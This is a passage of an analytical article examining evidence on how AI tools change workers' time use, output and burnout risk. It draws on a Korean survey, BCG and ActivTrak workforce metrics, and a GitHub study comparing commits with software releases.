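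Suh and Oh asked people to choose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and say how AI had changed the weekly time each one took. People then rated how much they produced, with 100 as the level before they used AI. This separates time from output, which ActivTrak's categories can't do. Of 156 tasks with enough responses, 140 took less time with AI. Time fell most for problem-solving and data analysis, by 11.8%. The few tasks that took longer mostly involved physical coordination or customer complaints.

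Savings varied, with about half of users reporting almost no change and a small group saving more than 20% of their time. The overall average was 3.8%, but the two occupational groups with the largest savings averaged about 2.8% and 1.9%. An overall average can't be higher than every group's average if Suh and Oh calculated them all in the same way.

The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero, at 0.008. Suh and Oh concluded that workers had mostly taken their gains as leisure on the job, such as longer breaks, instead of producing more. But the correlation shows only that people who saved more time did not tend to raise their output more than others. If every user had produced 20% more, regardless of how much time they saved, there would still be no correlation. Of the users, 36.1% said their output had fallen, often because they weren't yet used to the tools.

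The direct evidence on leisure is more useful. Among users, leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. If they had previously worked for 85% of their time at work, a 3.8% cut in working time would free about 3.2% of the day, and extra leisure would account for only about two fifths of that. The rest could have gone into shorter days or, as Mauch would expect, other work.

People who saved more time also reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output. AI may have made their work easier, but people who like a new tool may also overestimate how much time it saves.

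BCG's estimate of time savings is far higher. In its survey, 42% of regular AI users without management duties said they saved at least a full workday each week, or about 20% of their time. BCG surveyed white-collar workers a year later, so some difference is natural, but both results depend on people's own estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. BCG also found that two thirds of these employees had little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved. More than half did not put it into more strategic work, though they may have used it for other work.

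The Korean estimate also suggests a limit to Mauch's explanation. If AI saved ActivTrak's adopters 3.8% of a productive day of 6 hours 17 minutes, they would have about 14 minutes to fill with other work. That isn't enough to raise someone's time in email from 30 minutes to 61, let alone double the time spent in chat and business software as well. Saved time could account for these increases only if AI saved the adopters far more time than it saved the Korean workers.

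The Korean survey doesn't rule out Ranganathan's explanation. Suh and Oh asked about people's main tasks, so a product manager who had started writing code on the side might have reported the time saved on product management and left out the coding. Korean workers may also have had more freedom to rest than ActivTrak's adopters, who had good reason to fill spare time with something that looked like work because their employers recorded every active window.

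### Less burnout and more disengagement

ActivTrak has its own figures that appear to show less strain, although they come from the full panel rather than the adopter sample.

| Full panel | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy work patterns | 66% | 75% |
| Overutilised | 12% | 7% |
| Underutilised | 22% | 18% |
| At risk of burnout | About 6% | 5% |
| At risk of disengagement | 19% | 23% |

ActivTrak also found that AI users spent 9% more days in healthy patterns than non-users. In the same report, it called the fall in burnout risk "a genuine win" but said that AI does not reduce workloads.

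ActivTrak calculates the risk of burnout and disengagement from productive hours, not from how people feel. Each employer sets a goal for daily productive hours, and ActivTrak counts someone as overutilised when they exceed it by more than a set percentage. An employee is "at risk of burnout" after being overutilised for more than 75% of the year, and "at risk of disengagement" after spending more than 75% of it too far below the goal. ActivTrak would therefore class an exhausted person who meets the goal exactly as having a healthy pattern, and an employer can reduce the number of people counted as at risk of burnout by raising the goal.

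However, disengagement risk rose. ActivTrak describes the employees at risk as "chronically under-challenged" and argues that when overload falls, the freed capacity doesn't automatically go to better work. The rise fits poorly with the claim that AI adds to workloads. If AI saved people time and nobody gave them anything else to do, their productive hours would fall and more of them would count as disengaged. The rise is therefore more consistent with Suh and Oh's findings than with Mauch's explanation. But ActivTrak hasn't published disengagement figures separately for AI users, so the rise may have nothing to do with AI.

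People can also fall below the goal because they work away from a computer. Education had by far the highest disengagement risk, at 64%, most likely because teachers spend much of the day in classrooms, so even overworked teachers may count as disengaged.

There is also a problem with the numbers. If 23% of employees were underutilised for more than 75% of the year, they alone would bring the average share of employees underutilised on a given day to at least 17.25%:

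**23% × 75% = 17.25%**

ActivTrak puts underutilised employees at 18%, but it also reports that a larger share were underutilised most of the time. If the 18% is a daily average, everyone outside that larger group would have fallen far below their goal on only about one day in a hundred, which is hard to believe. If it is based on each person's average for the year, it is strange that it is the smaller figure. ActivTrak probably calculated the two figures from different groups or with different rules.

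### The analysis of 120,620 employees

ActivTrak's analysis of 120,620 employees, released in July 2026, used similar measures but reached a more positive conclusion about workloads. Altemus (2026) wrote in *AI Adoption Maturity 1H 2026* that the data suggested "the exact opposite" of the fear that AI leads to a "treadmill of overwork".

The analysis sorts AI users into three stages. In the first, which covers 27% of all employees, people mostly ask AI questions. In the second, with 14%, they use it to draft text and do routine tasks. In the third, with 2%, AI is part of several steps in their work. However, Altemus defines the stages by how often people use AI and how much active time they spend in it, not by what they use it for, so someone who uses AI all day for personal matters could reach the third stage.

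Healthy utilisation was 69.2% among non-users, 75% in the second stage and 69.4% in the third. Farris (2026), in *What 120,620 workers reveal about AI maturity*, took this as a sign that moderate use may be best for most employees. But Farris doesn't say whether the figure fell in the third stage because more people worked too much or because more people worked too little. Too little seems at least as likely, since people in that stage had shorter average days than those in the second.

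The healthy range is also wide, running from 4 to 9 productive hours a day according to ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026). An employee could more than double their time in work software, from 4 hours to 9, and still count as healthy. ActivTrak warns readers not to compare the release's figures with those in other reports, so its 75% has no clear relation to the 75% in March.

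Farris gives the example of a sales representative who creates a quote with one prompt instead of gathering information from five systems by hand. If that were typical of the second stage, those workers' time in business software should fall. In March, ActivTrak had found that time in business software nearly doubled after AI adoption. The company could check whether the example is typical by publishing the category changes for each stage. Those figures would also be more informative about workloads than healthy utilisation is.

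### What 95% productivity means

ActivTrak called spending 7–10% of working hours in AI tools a "sweet spot" because employees in that range had the highest productivity (95%). It reported that only 3% of users were in that range. For an average of about seven hours of screen time a day, the range equals 29 to 42 minutes a day in AI tools.

The 95% appears to be "productive efficiency", which ActivTrak defines in its glossary as the share of screen time that counts as productive. An accountant who spends 95% of their screen time in a spreadsheet scores 95%, even if the accounts contain errors. An accountant who finishes the same accounts in half the time and then reads the news online scores much lower.

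AI use can also raise this score directly if the employer has classified AI tools as productive. Suppose an employee spends 370 of 400 minutes in work-related software, for a score of 92.5%. If they replace ten minutes on an unclassified website with ten minutes in ChatGPT, the score rises to 95%, even if they use ChatGPT for something unrelated to work.

### Code written and software released

Researchers can compare activity with output in software development because programmers leave records at each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, so that colleagues secretly using AI wouldn't distort the comparison.

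For developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, the estimated increases were:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 30% |

There were 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each commit contributed less than half as much to released software as before. Someone who counted only commits would greatly overestimate the gain in released software.

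Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human review. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight on code and human effort, shows how strong this limit is. If *C* is the amount of code relative to its starting level and human effort stays the same, output relative to its own starting level is:

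**(0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)**

With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by about 24%. With an unlimited amount of code, it rises by only 26%.

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

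Software is an unusual case, and the study covers public code rather than the private systems that many companies build. Some of the extra commits came from AI agents working on their own, whereas ActivTrak's email figure measures people's time. But similar bottlenecks exist in office work. AI can help a salesperson write three times as many proposals, but the customer still has to read them and decide whether to buy, so the salesperson's email time might double while sales hardly change.
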